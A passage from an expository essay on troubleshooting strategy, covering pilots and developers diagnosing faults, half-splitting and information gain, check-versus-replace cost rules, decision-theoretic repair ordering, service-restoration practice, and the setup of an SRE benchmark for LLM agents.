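| Turn-and-bank indicator | Left bank | Left bank |
| Suction gauge | Normal | Zero |
| Directional gyro, which the same pump drives | Working | Unreliable |

The turn-and-bank indicator cannot separate these two hypotheses, because both predict the same reading. If the pilot thought there was a 60% chance that only the horizon had failed and a 40% chance that the pump had, seeing the left bank would leave those chances as they were. The suction gauge can separate them. Say that it gives a false reading 2% of the time, whichever hypothesis is true. After a reading of zero, the probability of a failed pump is

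(0.40 × 0.98) / (0.40 × 0.98 + 0.60 × 0.02) = 0.97

and after a normal reading it is about 0.01. A pilot who thinks only of the horizon has little reason to look at this gauge, and may go on steering by a directional gyro that has lost its drive. On the ground, a mechanic who accepted the pilot's diagnosis would fit a new horizon, and it would fail in the same way.

A useful sign of premature closure in a record is that the troubleshooter committed to a hypothesis without first making a check that would have come out differently if a plausible rival had been true. The pilots who settled on the horizon made no check that could distinguish a horizon fault from a pump fault, and Joel replaced the conveyor motor without first testing it against another plausible cause. The number of checks is a poor guide, since one successful pilot asked a single question, about the suction gauge, and another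 asked eight. In cases of fixation, the record includes a result that should have ended the hypothesis, but the troubleshooter carries on checking or replacing the same component.

### How professional developers revise their ideas

Professional programmers often lack the pilots' advantages of a single planted fault and a limited set of instruments. In *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice*, Li and Coblenz (2026) studied seven developers who worked on bugs in their own projects while thinking aloud, and five others who had broadcast their work live. Together, the developers spent about 11 hours on 17 debugging tasks and resolved 13. On average, they spent 12% of the time reproducing the bug, 57% updating their mental model, 13% working on a fix and 18% validating it.

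A mental model here is a developer's working picture of the system and what is wrong with it. Li and Coblenz divide it into uncertainty (what developers think they do not know) and speculation (what they think might be happening). None of the 12 developers stated a formal hypothesis. Their speculations were often too vague for any single check to count against, and developers tended to refine them as they learned more rather than reject them outright.

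One developer in the paper, P5, had a form that failed to fill in some fields automatically. P5 speculated about conflicting components, a bug in submitting the form, a faulty parser and a bad connection, but did not immediately check any of them, so as not to "jump to conclusions". Instead, P5 decided where to look next by working down from the web page towards the server, and eventually became confident that the cause was an operator that copies data from one object to another. This is close to the topographic search of the Risø technicians.

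Another developer, P2, took the opposite approach. A colleague whom P2 was mentoring had struggled with a page that kept crashing. P2 recognised the error message, said that two versions of some software were probably incompatible, and found a working solution with a web search. The task took 12 minutes. P2 used the same symptomatic search as Besnard's experts, on a fault that fitted the pattern.

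So the developers used both of the technicians' search strategies, but their ideas were less definite than those of Smith's pilots. What they were diagnosing probably explains much of this difference. A pilot who suspects ice knows to check the thermometer, whereas a developer who suspects "component conflicts" in tens of thousands of lines of code may have to read for some time before knowing what to check. Smith and colleagues also assigned each question to a hypothesis even when the pilot had not stated one, while Li and Coblenz interpreted loose talk without doing so. This difference in method would make the pilots look more definite even if both groups thought alike. Being observed may also have made the developers more careful than usual. One of them, P5, admitted to not always being so diligent on personal projects.

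Developers also avoided learning more about the system than they needed. P1, who knew less than 5% of a codebase of over a million lines, was investigating a deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever. P1 spent 52 minutes finding the change that had introduced it instead of studying the faulty behaviour directly. After nearly two and a half hours, P1 discovered that the latest version already contained a fix. Looking for an existing fix earlier might not have helped. P1 did spend 12 minutes looking for one, but the history was misleading because a contributor had reapplied an old patch under the same description.

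In 9 of the 17 tasks, a developer tested a first fix and then went back to updating their mental model. Some of these developers may have settled on a diagnosis too early, but the count alone can't establish that. Trying a fix can also be a useful test, because a developer can usually undo an edit in seconds and a failed fix is evidence against the idea behind it.

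## Choosing the next check

A troubleshooter with several suspected faults usually has more checks available than time to make them. The best next check depends on how likely each fault is, what each possible result would rule out, and how much time, effort or money the check takes. For simple systems, the best choice can be calculated, and psychologists have judged people's choices against the calculated ones.

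### Half-splitting

Suppose the packing plant has a scale whose signal passes through eight modules in a row on its way to a display. The signal entering module 1 is good, but the display shows nonsense. One module is faulty, each is equally likely to be the cause, and a bad signal stays bad through every later module. Marta can measure the signal between any two adjacent modules. A good reading rules out every module before that point, and a bad one rules out every module after it.

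She could work along the chain, measuring after module 1, then after module 2, and so on. A fault in module 1 takes one check to find, a fault in module 2 takes two, and a fault in module 7 takes seven. Module 8 also takes seven, because a good signal after module 7 leaves nothing else to suspect. The average is

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 7) / 8 = 4.375 checks.

Or she could start in the middle. A reading after module 4 leaves four suspects whatever the result, the next reading leaves two, and the third leaves one. This is called half-splitting, which means choosing the check that divides the remaining suspects into two equally likely groups. The advantage grows with the length of the chain. With 64 modules, half-splitting takes six checks, while working along the chain takes about 32 on average.

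The two groups have to be equal in probability, even if they differ in number. Suppose module 8 has failed so often that it carries half the probability, and the other seven share the rest equally. Marta should now measure just before module 8. Half the time the signal there is good, and she has found the fault with one check. Otherwise she has seven equally likely suspects. One takes two more checks to identify and the other six take three, for an average of 2.86. Overall, she averages 1 + 0.5 × 2.86 = 2.43 checks, compared with three if she splits the modules four and four.

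She needs fewer checks on average because the module most likely to be faulty is at the end of the chain. If module 4 were the most likely instead, she would need two readings to confirm the fault, a good one at its input and a bad one at its output, and her best sequence would average 2.64 checks.

### Entropy and expected information gain

Often no available check splits the suspects evenly, so the troubleshooter needs a way to compare uneven ones. A suspect with a probability of 1/8 is three halvings away from certainty, and one with a probability of 1/2 is one halving away. In general, the number of halvings is log₂(1/p). Nobody knows in advance which suspect is the faulty one, so the sensible figure is an average over all of them, weighted by probability. This average is the entropy, H:

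H = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

In words, entropy is the sum of each suspect's probability multiplied by the number of times 1 must be halved to reach that probability. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. Eight equal suspects give 8 × (1/8 × 3) = 3 bits. When module 8 has half the probability and the other seven share the rest equally, the entropy is (1/2 × 1) + 7 × (1/14 × 3.81) = 2.40 bits. If each check is reliable and has two possible results, the average number of checks needed to find the fault can't be lower than the entropy in bits, so Marta's average of 2.43 was almost as good as possible.

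The expected information gain of a check is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the result. Take a reading after module 1 when all eight modules are equally likely. One time in eight it is bad and no uncertainty remains. Seven times in eight it is good and leaves seven suspects, or 2.81 bits. The gain is 3 − (7/8 × 2.81) = 0.54 bits. Here are the gains for three of the possible readings:

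| Where Marta measures | All modules equally likely | Module 8 carries half the probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After module 1 | 0.54 bits | 0.37 bits |
| After module 4 | 1.00 bits | 0.86 bits |
| After module 7 | 0.54 bits | 1.00 bits |

If a check is reliable and every suspect predicts a definite result, the gain equals the entropy of the result, which de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, describe as somewhat surprising. This saves the troubleshooter from working out what would remain after each possible result. The harder the result is to predict, the more useful the check. Checking the turn-and-bank indicator had a gain of zero because it could not separate the pilots' two hypotheses. The same calculation can be used to choose which questions a language model asks a user.

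### When checks differ in cost

So far every check has cost the same. Suppose instead that the test point after module 2 is on the outside of the cabinet, where a reading takes 1 minute, and that every other reading takes 10 minutes because Marta has to open a panel. With all modules equally likely, the outside reading is the weaker check, since it splits the suspects two against six and gains 0.81 bits. It is still the better place to start:

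- If she starts after module 4, she spends 10 minutes. Half the time she then needs the outside reading and one more inside, which is 11 minutes, and half the time two more inside, which is 20. The average is 10 + 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 20 = 25.5 minutes.
- If she starts after module 2, she spends 1 minute. One time in four she then needs a single inside reading. Three times in four she has six suspects left, which take 2.67 inside readings on average. The total is 1 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 26.7 = 23.5 minutes.

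Starting with the weak check takes more checks on average, 3.25 instead of 3, but it saves two minutes. The two plans take the same time when an inside reading takes two minutes. If a reading takes less than that, she should start in the middle.

A quicker method is to divide each check's gain in bits by the minutes it takes and choose the check with the highest result. This usually gives the right answer, but it can fail because it accounts for only the next check. If an inside reading took a minute and a half, the outside reading would give 0.81 bits per minute and the inside one 0.67, yet starting in the middle would be about seven seconds faster.

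A check is also useless if the technician would do the same thing whatever the result. If the eight modules sit on two circuit boards, four on each, and the plant replaces whole boards, Marta needs only one reading, after module 4. The workshop that repairs the board will need two more readings to find the faulty module. If swapping a board takes less time than measuring it, Marta may prefer to swap it and see whether the fault clears, a choice the next section discusses.

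### Model-based diagnosis

Doing these sums by hand for a real circuit would take longer than most repairs. De Kleer and Williams wrote a program, the General Diagnostic Engine, to do them. It uses model-based diagnosis, in which an engineer describes how the parts connect and how each one behaves when healthy, and the program compares the model's predictions with the actual readings. The engineer doesn't have to list the ways each part can fail, because any part that doesn't behave as the model predicts is a suspect.

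One of their examples has three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, each of which should output 6. Adder A1 adds the outputs of M1 and M2, and adder A2 adds those of M2 and M3, so both adders should give 12. In fact A1 gives 10 and A2 gives 12. The program proceeds like this:

1. The 10 is wrong, so at least one of M1, M2 and A1 is faulty.
2. If M2 alone were faulty and had output 4, A2 would have given 10 as well. M2 can therefore be the cause only if a second fault, in M3 or A2, hides its error.
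3. That leaves four basic explanations: A1 alone, M1 alone, M2 with M3, or M2 with A2. If every part has a 1% chance of having failed, independently of the others, A1 and M1 have a probability of about 48% each.
4. The program looks for a reading that separates those two. The output of M1 should be 6 if A1 is faulty and 4 if M1 is, so it recommends measuring there.

M1's output was 6, which raised the probability that A1 was faulty to 94%, although A1 was working correctly. De Kleer and Williams had planted two faults that cancelled each other: M2's output was too low by 2, and A2 added 2 too many. The program identified these faults only because it kept measuring. M2's output was 4, which meant that M2 and at least one other component were certainly faulty, and a last reading put the probability that both M2 and A2 were faulty at 97%.

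De Kleer and Williams suggest that diagnosis can stop once the probability of one explanation approaches a threshold such as 90%, and that the threshold should be higher when a wrong diagnosis would be expensive. At 90%, the program would have stopped at A1, and a technician would have replaced a good adder. The program's arithmetic was correct, since two failures that conceal each other are rare. But the example shows why a troubleshooter should measure again after a repair, however confident the diagnosis.

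The main advantage of a model is that most of the probabilities can be calculated from it. De Kleer and Williams cite a calculation that diagnosis in medicine, where no comparable model of the patient exists, would require 2,420 conditional probabilities for ten hypotheses and five yes-or-no tests. Their program needs only the failure rate of each part and calculates the rest from the circuit model.

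Even the program looks only one measurement ahead, because comparing every possible sequence would take far too much computing. For devices with very many test points, de Kleer and Williams suggest skipping the search for the best measurement and taking the first one found that splits the candidates roughly in half. Simpler methods are also still in use. DSI's *Multiple Fault*, a manual page for software that designs diagnostic procedures, describes half-splitting weighted by failure probabilities and recommends one version of it for tests that are all fairly easy, quick or cheap.

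### How people depart from the best sequence

The engineer William Rouse began a long series of experiments on this in the 1970s, using networks of connected boxes on a screen. *Effect of Test Result Uncertainty on the Performance of a Context-Free Troubleshooting* (Baran, 1982) used a version with 25 boxes, in which each box passes signals to boxes on its right and at most one is faulty. In one problem, the outputs of boxes 21 and 22 are bad and the other three outputs are good. Someone who uses all five outputs can identify box 17 as the fault without further tests, because it is the only box that feeds both 21 and 22 and nothing else, while someone who looks only at the bad outputs will suspect every box that feeds either of them.

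*Human problem solving performance in a fault diagnosis task* (Rouse, 1978) reports that people fell further short of the optimum as the networks they were diagnosing grew. When the experiment set the pace, they turned to fairly brute-force strategies. They made far fewer mistaken diagnoses when a computer did the bookkeeping. Baran cites another of Rouse's findings, that people tend to discount information about what has not failed.

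These departures are regular enough to predict. *A Rule-Based Model of Human Problem Solving Performance in Fault Diagnosis Tasks* (Rouse, Rouse and Pellegrino, 1980) modelled the choices of 118 people in one task and 36 in another as a ranked list of rules of thumb. The model matched slightly more than 90% of their choices. Hunt (1981), in *Human Pattern Recognition and Information Seeking in Simulated Fault Diagnosis Tasks*, had 34 people solve 5,440 problems over ten weeks, and built a model with separate rules for symptomatic and topographic search. According to Georgia Tech's *Human Problem Solving Performance in Fault Diagnosis Tasks* (1982), Hunt's model matched half of their actions exactly and used the same rules about 70% of the time. The tasks and models differed too much to compare the two success rates, but people don't appear to have tested at random in either study.

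More recent experiments help to separate mistakes from sensible shortcuts. In *Individual differences in strategy use and performance during fault diagnosis*, Shreeves, Gugerty and Moore (2020) analysed data from 279 students in three studies. Each student had to find the one rusty tank in a network of water tanks that took in clean water and put out rusty water. Testing a pipe cost an imaginary $10 and took 2.5 seconds, while checking a tank cost much more and took much longer. The instructions were to keep costs down.

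The students fell into recognisable groups. Those who used elimination ruled out every tank that fed a clean output. Those who used general backtracking considered every tank upstream of the rust and tested somewhere among them, ignoring the clean outputs. In stepwise backtracking, the student tested the pipes leading into the rusty output and followed the rust upstream one tank at a time. The ranges cover the averages from the three studies:

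| Strategy | Share of students | Tests per problem | Seconds spent choosing each test | Seconds per problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elimination | 18% | 1.6–1.8 | 27–41 | 69–90 |
| General backtracking | 38–47% | 5.5–6.1 | 5–7 | 70–86 |
| Stepwise backtracking | 14–22% | 4.9–5.9 | 3–4 | 42–63 |

Most of the remaining students used elimination some of the time.

Stepwise backtracking took about three times as many tests as elimination, but it was the fastest method. These students did badly by the standard in the instructions, but they saved their own time and spent only imaginary money. On these averages, an extra ten seconds per test would have been more than enough to make elimination faster than stepwise backtracking.

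General backtracking is harder to defend because it saved neither money nor time. It took as many tests as the stepwise method and as long as elimination. It may have saved mental effort, though. Between 57% and 72% of the consistent eliminators marked tanks on the screen to keep track of them, compared with about a fifth of the general backtrackers, and students with higher scores on reasoning tests used elimination more. This fits Rouse's result with computer bookkeeping. But all the students could use the markers, and some may not have realised that they could learn anything from a clean output.

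The Risø recordings don't show whether speed or habit governs a search, and Shreeves and colleagues came close to testing this. In preliminary testing there was no delay after a pipe test, and many participants backtracked with a rapid series of tests. The researchers added the 2.5-second delay to encourage them to use fewer tests. They didn't run a controlled comparison, and most students still backtracked with the delay. The time a test takes therefore probably explains part of how people search, and habit another part.

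### Where the method breaks down

Half-splitting assumes one fault, steady symptoms, accurate readings and a complete list of suspects. Two faults in Marta's chain would cause little trouble as long as neither hid the other. If modules 2 and 6 had both failed, she would find and repair module 2, see that the display still showed nonsense, and start again. Considering every combination in advance is harder, because eight modules that can each be healthy or faulty give 256 possibilities, while a single fault gives eight. The General Diagnostic Engine keeps this manageable by storing only the smallest sets of faults that explain the readings.

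Intermittent faults are more misleading, and de Kleer and Williams exclude them. Suppose module 2 fails for a few seconds at a time. If Marta measures after module 4 while module 2 is working, she gets a good reading, rules out modules 1 to 4, and then searches only the wrong half. She can avoid this by watching the display as she measures and counting a good reading only if the display is showing nonsense at that moment.

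Unreliable instruments cause a similar problem. If a reading is wrong one time in four, an even split gains only 0.19 bits instead of 1. Someone who trusts three such readings in a row will reach the right module only 0.75³ = 42% of the time. Taking each reading three times and going with the majority raises this to 60%, but it requires nine readings and works only if the errors are independent, which they aren't when a badly calibrated meter gives the same wrong reading each time.

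Baran tested 64 paid college students with false readings of this kind. One group got only true results, and in another group a quarter of the results were false. A third group was shown half of the good results as bad, and a fourth was shown half of the bad results as good. False readings made performance worse, but Baran found no significant difference between the types of error. In principle the type should matter, because when only bad results can be misreported, a reading of "bad" is always true, and an even split still gains 0.31 bits. But the students had been told only that the equipment would sometimes give false readings, which is not enough to exploit the difference. With 16 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

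A fault that is missing from the list is the hardest to notice, because every possible set of results points to some module. Suppose a short circuit at the input of module 6 weakens module 5's output signal. Marta finds a good signal entering module 5 and a bad one leaving it, so she replaces a healthy module. Model-based diagnosis has the same weakness wherever the model leaves out a connection, although it can handle a listed part that fails in an unforeseen way. Marta could disconnect module 6 and measure module 5's output again. If the signal recovers, module 5 is not at fault.

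## Deciding when to intervene

At some point a troubleshooter has to stop checking and change something. Changing the wrong thing wastes time and perhaps a part, and may introduce a new fault or destroy evidence. But checks also take time, during which the system stays broken. With rough estimates of these risks and delays, a technician can work out whether one more check is worth making.

### When to check first

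Suppose Marta suspects that the drive unit on a packing machine is faulty, and the chance that she is right is p. She can swap the unit in 30 minutes, or spend 10 minutes on a check that will show for certain whether it is faulty.

- If she swaps the unit at once, she pays for the swap whatever happens. With probability 1 − p she is wrong, and then she also pays for any harm the swap does.
- If she checks first, she pays for the check and for any delay it causes. She then pays for the swap only if the unit is faulty, which has probability p.

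If the unit is sound, she has to go on searching either way, so the cost of that search cancels out. She should therefore check first when

cost of check + cost of delay < (1 − p) × (cost of intervention + harm if wrong)

The right-hand side is what the check saves on average by preventing a wrong swap. If neither delay nor a wrong swap does any harm, the condition is 10 < (1 − p) × 30, so Marta should check first if p is below 2/3. Now suppose a wrong swap upsets the machine's calibration, which takes her another 240 minutes to fix. The condition becomes 10 < (1 − p) × 270, so she should check first if p is below about 0.96.

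Here is the same calculation for some other cases, with all costs in minutes:

| Situation | Check plus delay | Intervention plus harm | Intervene first if p is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drive unit, harmless to swap | 10 | 30 | 0.67 |
| Drive unit, with recalibration after a wrong swap | 10 | 270 | 0.96 |
| Conveyor motor that takes an hour to fit | 2 | 60 | 0.97 |
| Leak that does 15 minutes' worth of damage during a 10-minute check | 25 | 30 | 0.17 |
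| Plug-in part that is quicker to swap than to test | 2 | 1 | Any value |

If replacing the conveyor motor took Joel an hour, he should have measured its windings first unless he was 97% sure that it had burnt out. The last row describes the vacuum tubes that the Risø technicians replaced without testing. When a swap is harmless and takes less time than the check, checking first cannot save time, however unsure the technician is that the part is faulty.

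A stopped production line doesn't by itself justify skipping the check. If each minute of downtime costs £50, the 10-minute check costs £500 and the 30-minute swap costs £1,500, so the threshold is still 2/3. The case for skipping the check is stronger when waiting makes the problem worse, as with the leak, or when an intervention would restart the line whatever the fault is.

The rule also needs an estimate of p, and people's estimates are probably too high. Gettys and his co-authors found that people overestimate how complete their lists of explanations are, and leaving out an explanation inflates the probability people assign to the rest. In the recalibration case, wrongly skipping the check loses more time than checking unnecessarily. A technician who is right 98% of the time but checks anyway loses about 5 minutes on average. One who skips the check because they feel 98% sure, but is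 right only 80% of the time, loses 44. A technician who is unsure how far to trust a strong hunch should therefore usually check.

Doctors make a similar choice between testing a patient and starting treatment. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts two cases. A doctor may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill if treatment is delayed. But a doctor wants to be almost certain that a suspicious lung lesion is cancer before giving chemotherapy, because the treatment is very toxic and does great harm if the diagnosis is wrong.

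Medical tests are also imperfect, and *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how Pauker and Kassirer allowed for this with two cut-offs for the probability of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat when the probability is below the lower cut-off, and should treat without testing when it is above the upper one. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* illustrates the upper cut-off with a patient so likely to have tuberculosis that the doctor would start treatment even after a negative result.

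The same thing happens with machines. Say a quick test misses a faulty motor one time in ten but never condemns a good one. If Marta is 95% sure that the motor is faulty, a clean result still leaves her

(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05) = 66% sure.

If she would replace the motor at 66%, she has no use for the test.

### Trying repairs in order

Often there are several possible repairs and no good way of testing the parts. Suppose a label printer has stopped, and Marta has three suspects that she can only replace:

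| Part | Chance that it is faulty | Minutes to replace | Chance per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Print head | 0.6 | 60 | 0.01 |
| Cable | 0.3 | 10 | 0.03 |
| Sensor | 0.1 | 5 | 0.02 |

Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse worked out the best order for such cases in 1995, in a method they called decision-theoretic troubleshooting. Breese and Heckerman (1996), in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, restate it and extend it. The troubleshooter divides each part's probability of being faulty by the cost of trying it, and starts with the highest result. For the printer, this means cable, sensor, print head. Marta always replaces the cable, goes on to the sensor 70% of the time and reaches the print head 60% of the time, so her average is

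10 + 0.7 × 5 + 0.6 × 60 = 49.5 minutes.

If she tries the parts from most to least likely, she takes an average of 60 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 64.5 minutes. Going from quickest to slowest takes an average of 50 minutes, nearly as good as the best order here.

Comparing two adjacent items on the list shows why the ratio works. If Marta tries the print head before the cable, she wastes 60 minutes in the 30% of cases where the cable is at fault, an average loss of 18 minutes. If she tries the cable first, she wastes 10 minutes in the 60% of cases where the print head is at fault, an average loss of 6 minutes. The cable should therefore go first, although it is only half as likely to be the cause. Repeating this comparison for every adjacent pair puts the whole list in order of probability divided by time.

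The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The device is definitely not working, and exactly one part is to blame.
- After each repair, the troubleshooter can see whether the device works.
- The troubleshooter can either test a part with certainty, and repairs it at once if it is bad, or cannot test it at all and has to replace it on suspicion.
- The cost of each step does not depend on the steps before it.
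- The troubleshooter makes no other checks along the way.

The fourth assumption often fails in real repairs. Once Marta has taken off a cover to reach the cable, for instance, anything else behind that cover takes less work to replace.

For a part that Marta can test, only the test time counts in the ratio, because she will have to repair the part anyway if it is faulty. Suppose she finds a 5-minute test for the print head. The print head's ratio rises from 0.01 to 0.12, which puts it first, and the average time falls to 5 + 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 45.5 minutes. If the test took more than nine minutes, she should skip it and try the cable and sensor first. Under the check-or-act rule alone, she would accept a test of up to 24 minutes, because the rule compares the test only with replacing the print head immediately. A troubleshooter who uses that rule should first check whether another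 repair is quick enough to try before either.

Other checks turn the plan into a branching tree, in which each result leads to a different next step. *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting: Hardness of Approximation* (2013) defines the expected cost of repair for such a tree as the probability of each ending multiplied by the total cost of reaching it, added up over all the endings. A plan that ends half the time at a cost of 1, and otherwise at a cost of 3, has an expected cost of 2. The number of possible trees makes the best one hard to find. Breese and Heckerman describe the search as intractable, so their program approximates it. For each available check, the program considers a plan that starts with that check and continues only with repairs, in the best order for each result. It carries out the first step of the plan with the lowest expected cost, updates the probabilities and starts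 again.

The program can also recommend changing the system temporarily in order to learn something. In one example, a computer fails to print on a network printer. Starting on repairs straight away has an expected cost of 13.62 minutes, and finding out the printer's location first has an expected cost of 13.71. The program's recommendation is to switch to local printing and see what happens:

1. Changing the setting and later changing it back takes 2 minutes.
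2. There is a 42% chance that the computer prints. That largely clears the computer itself, and the remaining repairs take 7.07 minutes on average.
3. There is a 58% chance that it does not. That points to the print driver or another local problem, and the remaining repairs take 13.83 minutes.
4. The total is 12.98 minutes.

Switching the setting is an intervention, and it is the best first step even though nobody knows the fault yet. In simulated printing problems, the program averaged 13.4 minutes with such changes and 14.4 without them. The advantage may be smaller in practice, because the simulation appears to have drawn its faults from the same probabilities the program used to plan, which a real help desk would have to estimate. Microsoft supplied a printing troubleshooter based on the method with its support kit for Windows 95, but without the part that suggested changes of setting.

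### Restoring service before finding the fault

How much a troubleshooter needs to know depends on the purpose of the diagnosis. In *Diagnostic reasoning in action*, Rasmussen (1991) distinguishes diagnoses by their ultimate aim: explanation, compensation, repair or punishment. To compensate for a disturbance, an operator needs to know what to adjust to counteract it, while a repair requires knowing which component failed.

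In the control-room sequence that Goodstein and colleagues laid out, operators first adjust a control to reduce the danger, then look for the cause. If the temperature is rising, for example, reducing the energy input will bring it under control whether the cause is a problem with energy transfer, a reduced load or poor cooling. If those three causes are equally likely, a repair aimed at one of them has a one-in-three chance of being right, but reducing the input should work for all three. A mitigation can therefore be almost certain to work even when no explanation of the fault is better than a guess, and the check-or-act rule then favours acting first.

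Engineers who run large online services follow much the same order. *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running such services, tells engineers in a major outage to ignore any instinct to look for the root cause first. They should instead make the system work as well as it can, for example by sending traffic away from a broken group of servers or switching off some features. The chapter compares this with the training of new pilots, who learn to fly the aeroplane first in an emergency and troubleshoot second. Stabilising a system can also mean freezing it, which may be better than letting it run if a bug might be corrupting data beyond recovery.

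In *Generic mitigations*, Mace (2020) recommends preparing a few interventions that work against many kinds of outage, such as a rollback, which returns the software to an earlier working version, or a drain, which moves users' requests to a healthy location. Mace argues that engineers can use these without fully understanding the outage, and that a team should judge itself by how soon its users get relief.

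Suppose a rollback takes 5 minutes and has a 60% chance of working, while finding and fixing the cause takes 45 minutes. Trying the rollback first gives an average outage of 5 + 0.4 × 45 = 23 minutes. With these times, the rollback is worth trying first if its chance of working is more than one in nine. If it works, the engineers still have to find the cause, but users have their service back in the meantime.

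Some diagnosis is still necessary. Mace gives the example of an engineer who drains one location to stop errors caused by a new release, then sees the same errors half an hour later when the next location receives the release. The engineer needed to know that the release was to blame, because that would have pointed to a rollback, but did not need to find the faulty line of code.

A mitigation can also do more damage than the outage. During a fifteen-minute global outage of YouTube in 2016, engineers tried a risky form of load shedding (dropping some requests so that the servers can handle the rest), which set off a cascade of further failures. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* (Walcer, Guliani and colleagues) concludes that the risk of a mitigation should match the severity of the outage, and that engineers should test it before they need it. In the check-or-act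 rule, that risk belongs under "harm if wrong", and it is hard to estimate for a mitigation that nobody has used before.

This guidance is the advice of experienced engineers, and it includes no comparison of outages where a team restored service first with similar ones where it diagnosed first. It also comes from a company with spare servers and earlier software versions to fall back on, whereas Marta's plant has only one conveyor. She can reset the relay to get a lorry loaded, but the bearing will keep wearing while the belt runs. Restoring service is also weak evidence that the fault has been found, whether a person or an LLM agent did the work.

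Acting early can make the later diagnosis harder. Google therefore advises engineers to save evidence such as logs even when they are hurrying to restore service. If a restart would erase a log and copying it takes a minute, copying it first is usually worth the delay. Marta could likewise record the motor current and which switch had tripped before resetting anything.

### Replacing a part to test it

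The derivation of the check-or-act rule assumed that a technician learns as much from a failed swap as from the check. When this is true, a cheap swap is as good as a test. Civil airlines have a procedure based on this idea called "Subject To Aircraft Check", which Khan, Phillips and colleagues (2014) describe in *No Fault Found Events in Maintenance Engineering Part 1*. An engineer replaces a suspect unit with one known to work, and the airline sets the old unit aside. If the same fault appears on the next flight or soon afterwards, the old unit was probably sound and goes back into stock. Otherwise, it goes to the workshop for repair.

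An engineer learns less from a swap when the symptom comes and goes. Suppose the fault appears on one flight in ten, and the engineer thinks there is an even chance that the old unit caused it. The next flight after the swap is certain to be clean if the old unit was to blame, but it has a 90% chance of being clean even if it wasn't. One clean flight should therefore raise the engineer's estimate only from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 53%. Raising it to 91% would take 22 clean flights in a row. Joel's new motor ran for forty minutes, which was weak evidence that he had fixed anything, because a cool motor and a freshly reset relay would have run for a while anyway.

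An intervention also puts earlier observations out of date. Breese and Heckerman give the example of a printer icon that has turned grey. If the user reconnects the network, the icon may return to normal, or it may stay grey because something else was wrong with it. Their program handles this with two linked copies of its model, one for before the change and one for after. The copies share whatever the change could not have affected, such as an icon that is stuck on grey. A technician can do the same on paper by noting which readings came before each change and repeating those the change might have altered.

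Even a small change made to gather information can mislead. Google warns that turning on more detailed logging may further slow down a service that is already slow, so the engineer cannot tell whether the problem is getting worse on its own or because of the logging. Google recommends making such changes systematically and recording them so that the engineer can restore the system to its earlier state.

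*Common Diagnostic Mistakes in Control Systems*, from an online textbook for technicians, calls swapping parts with no shortlist "Easter-egging", after children who hunt for eggs that could be anywhere. It suggests that failing to gather data may be technicians' most common mistake. If 20 parts are equally suspect and each takes 10 minutes to replace, a technician who replaces them one by one will need 105 minutes on average to fix the fault. A 10-minute check that halves the list reduces the average to 65 minutes, 10 for the check and 55 for the replacements.

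### When the old part was good

Maintenance records give some idea of how often technicians remove the wrong part. When a workshop tests a unit and cannot reproduce the reported problem, it labels the unit "no fault found". Khan and colleagues reviewed studies of such events and collected these figures:

- British Airways found no fault in 13.8% of the components it removed outside scheduled maintenance in 1992, at a cost of £17.6 million a year. For avionics, the aircraft's electronic equipment, the share was 26.6%.
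- Most avionics engineers put the rate for a given system at between 30% and 50%.
- Rates for some naval avionics reach 60%.
- Customers return about 14% of mobile phones as faulty within a year of buying them, and about 63% of those phones have no detectable fault.

The rate depends heavily on what people count. In 1995, a British Airways engineer put it at 38%, at a cost of £34 million a year, according to the aviation news service FlightGlobal. That figure covered replaceable electronic units tested in the workshop, so it does not show that the airline's maintenance had become much worse since 1992.

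"No fault found" also doesn't always mean that the technician removed a good part. Ungar separates false alarms, where nothing is wrong with the unit, from intermittent failures, which are real and repairable but don't appear on the test bench. If a workshop passes a unit with an intermittent failure, the fault goes back into service. Khan and colleagues describe an intermittent failure in the electrical power system of an Airbus A321 flying at 36,000 feet. The pilots' displays flickered or went blank, the left wing dipped by 10 degrees, and the aircraft strayed 37 kilometres off course before landing safely. So these rates are poor estimates of needless replacement, but they do show that many removals end without a confirmed diagnosis.

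Technicians often have a sensible reason for removing good parts. Khan and colleagues describe crews who are under pressure to return an aircraft to service and have narrowed a fault to three units. Replacing all three can be quicker than finding the bad one. If replacing all three takes 30 minutes, and finding and replacing only the bad one takes 45, the crew saves 15 minutes but sends two working units away for testing. In a theoretical example elsewhere in the review, returning one unit through the supply chain costs £10,000. At that price, the two working units add £20,000, which is worthwhile only if each minute on the ground costs more than about £1,300.

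The crew and the workshop would therefore put different figures into the check-or-act rule. The crew would count only the ten minutes an unnecessary swap takes, while the organisation would also count the £10,000 it costs. Khan and colleagues say that the British armed forces once had little incentive to reduce this waste, because their own maintenance and supply organisations could absorb the extra repairs, which helped to justify those organisations' existence.

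## How LLM agents handle failures in running services

Large online services usually consist of dozens to thousands of small programs, called microservices, that call one another over a network. Site reliability engineers keep these services running, and companies have begun to hand part of this work to LLM agents. The work is well suited to a comparison with human technicians because an agent can read logs and measurements in seconds, it can change the live system, and the symptoms often appear several programs away from the fault.

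### Planted faults in a live cluster

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the most detailed records of how agents handle failures in running services. It is a benchmark, or standard set of problems with a scoring method. Each of its 90 problems starts with a working application, such as a hotel booking site, that receives simulated user traffic. The application runs on a cluster of computers under Kubernetes, widely used software that starts programs and restarts those that crash. The researchers then plant one or more faults, ranging from a wrong network port to a failing disk. The cluster keeps running, so an agent can see the effects of its actions, whereas some other benchmarks, such as Cloud-OpsBench, supply only a recorded snapshot.

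The researchers ran every problem both with and without "noise", meaning minor disturbances unrelated to the fault that soon clear up on their own, such as a program crashing and restarting. In the noisy runs, two randomly chosen disturbances began every five minutes and lasted two minutes each.

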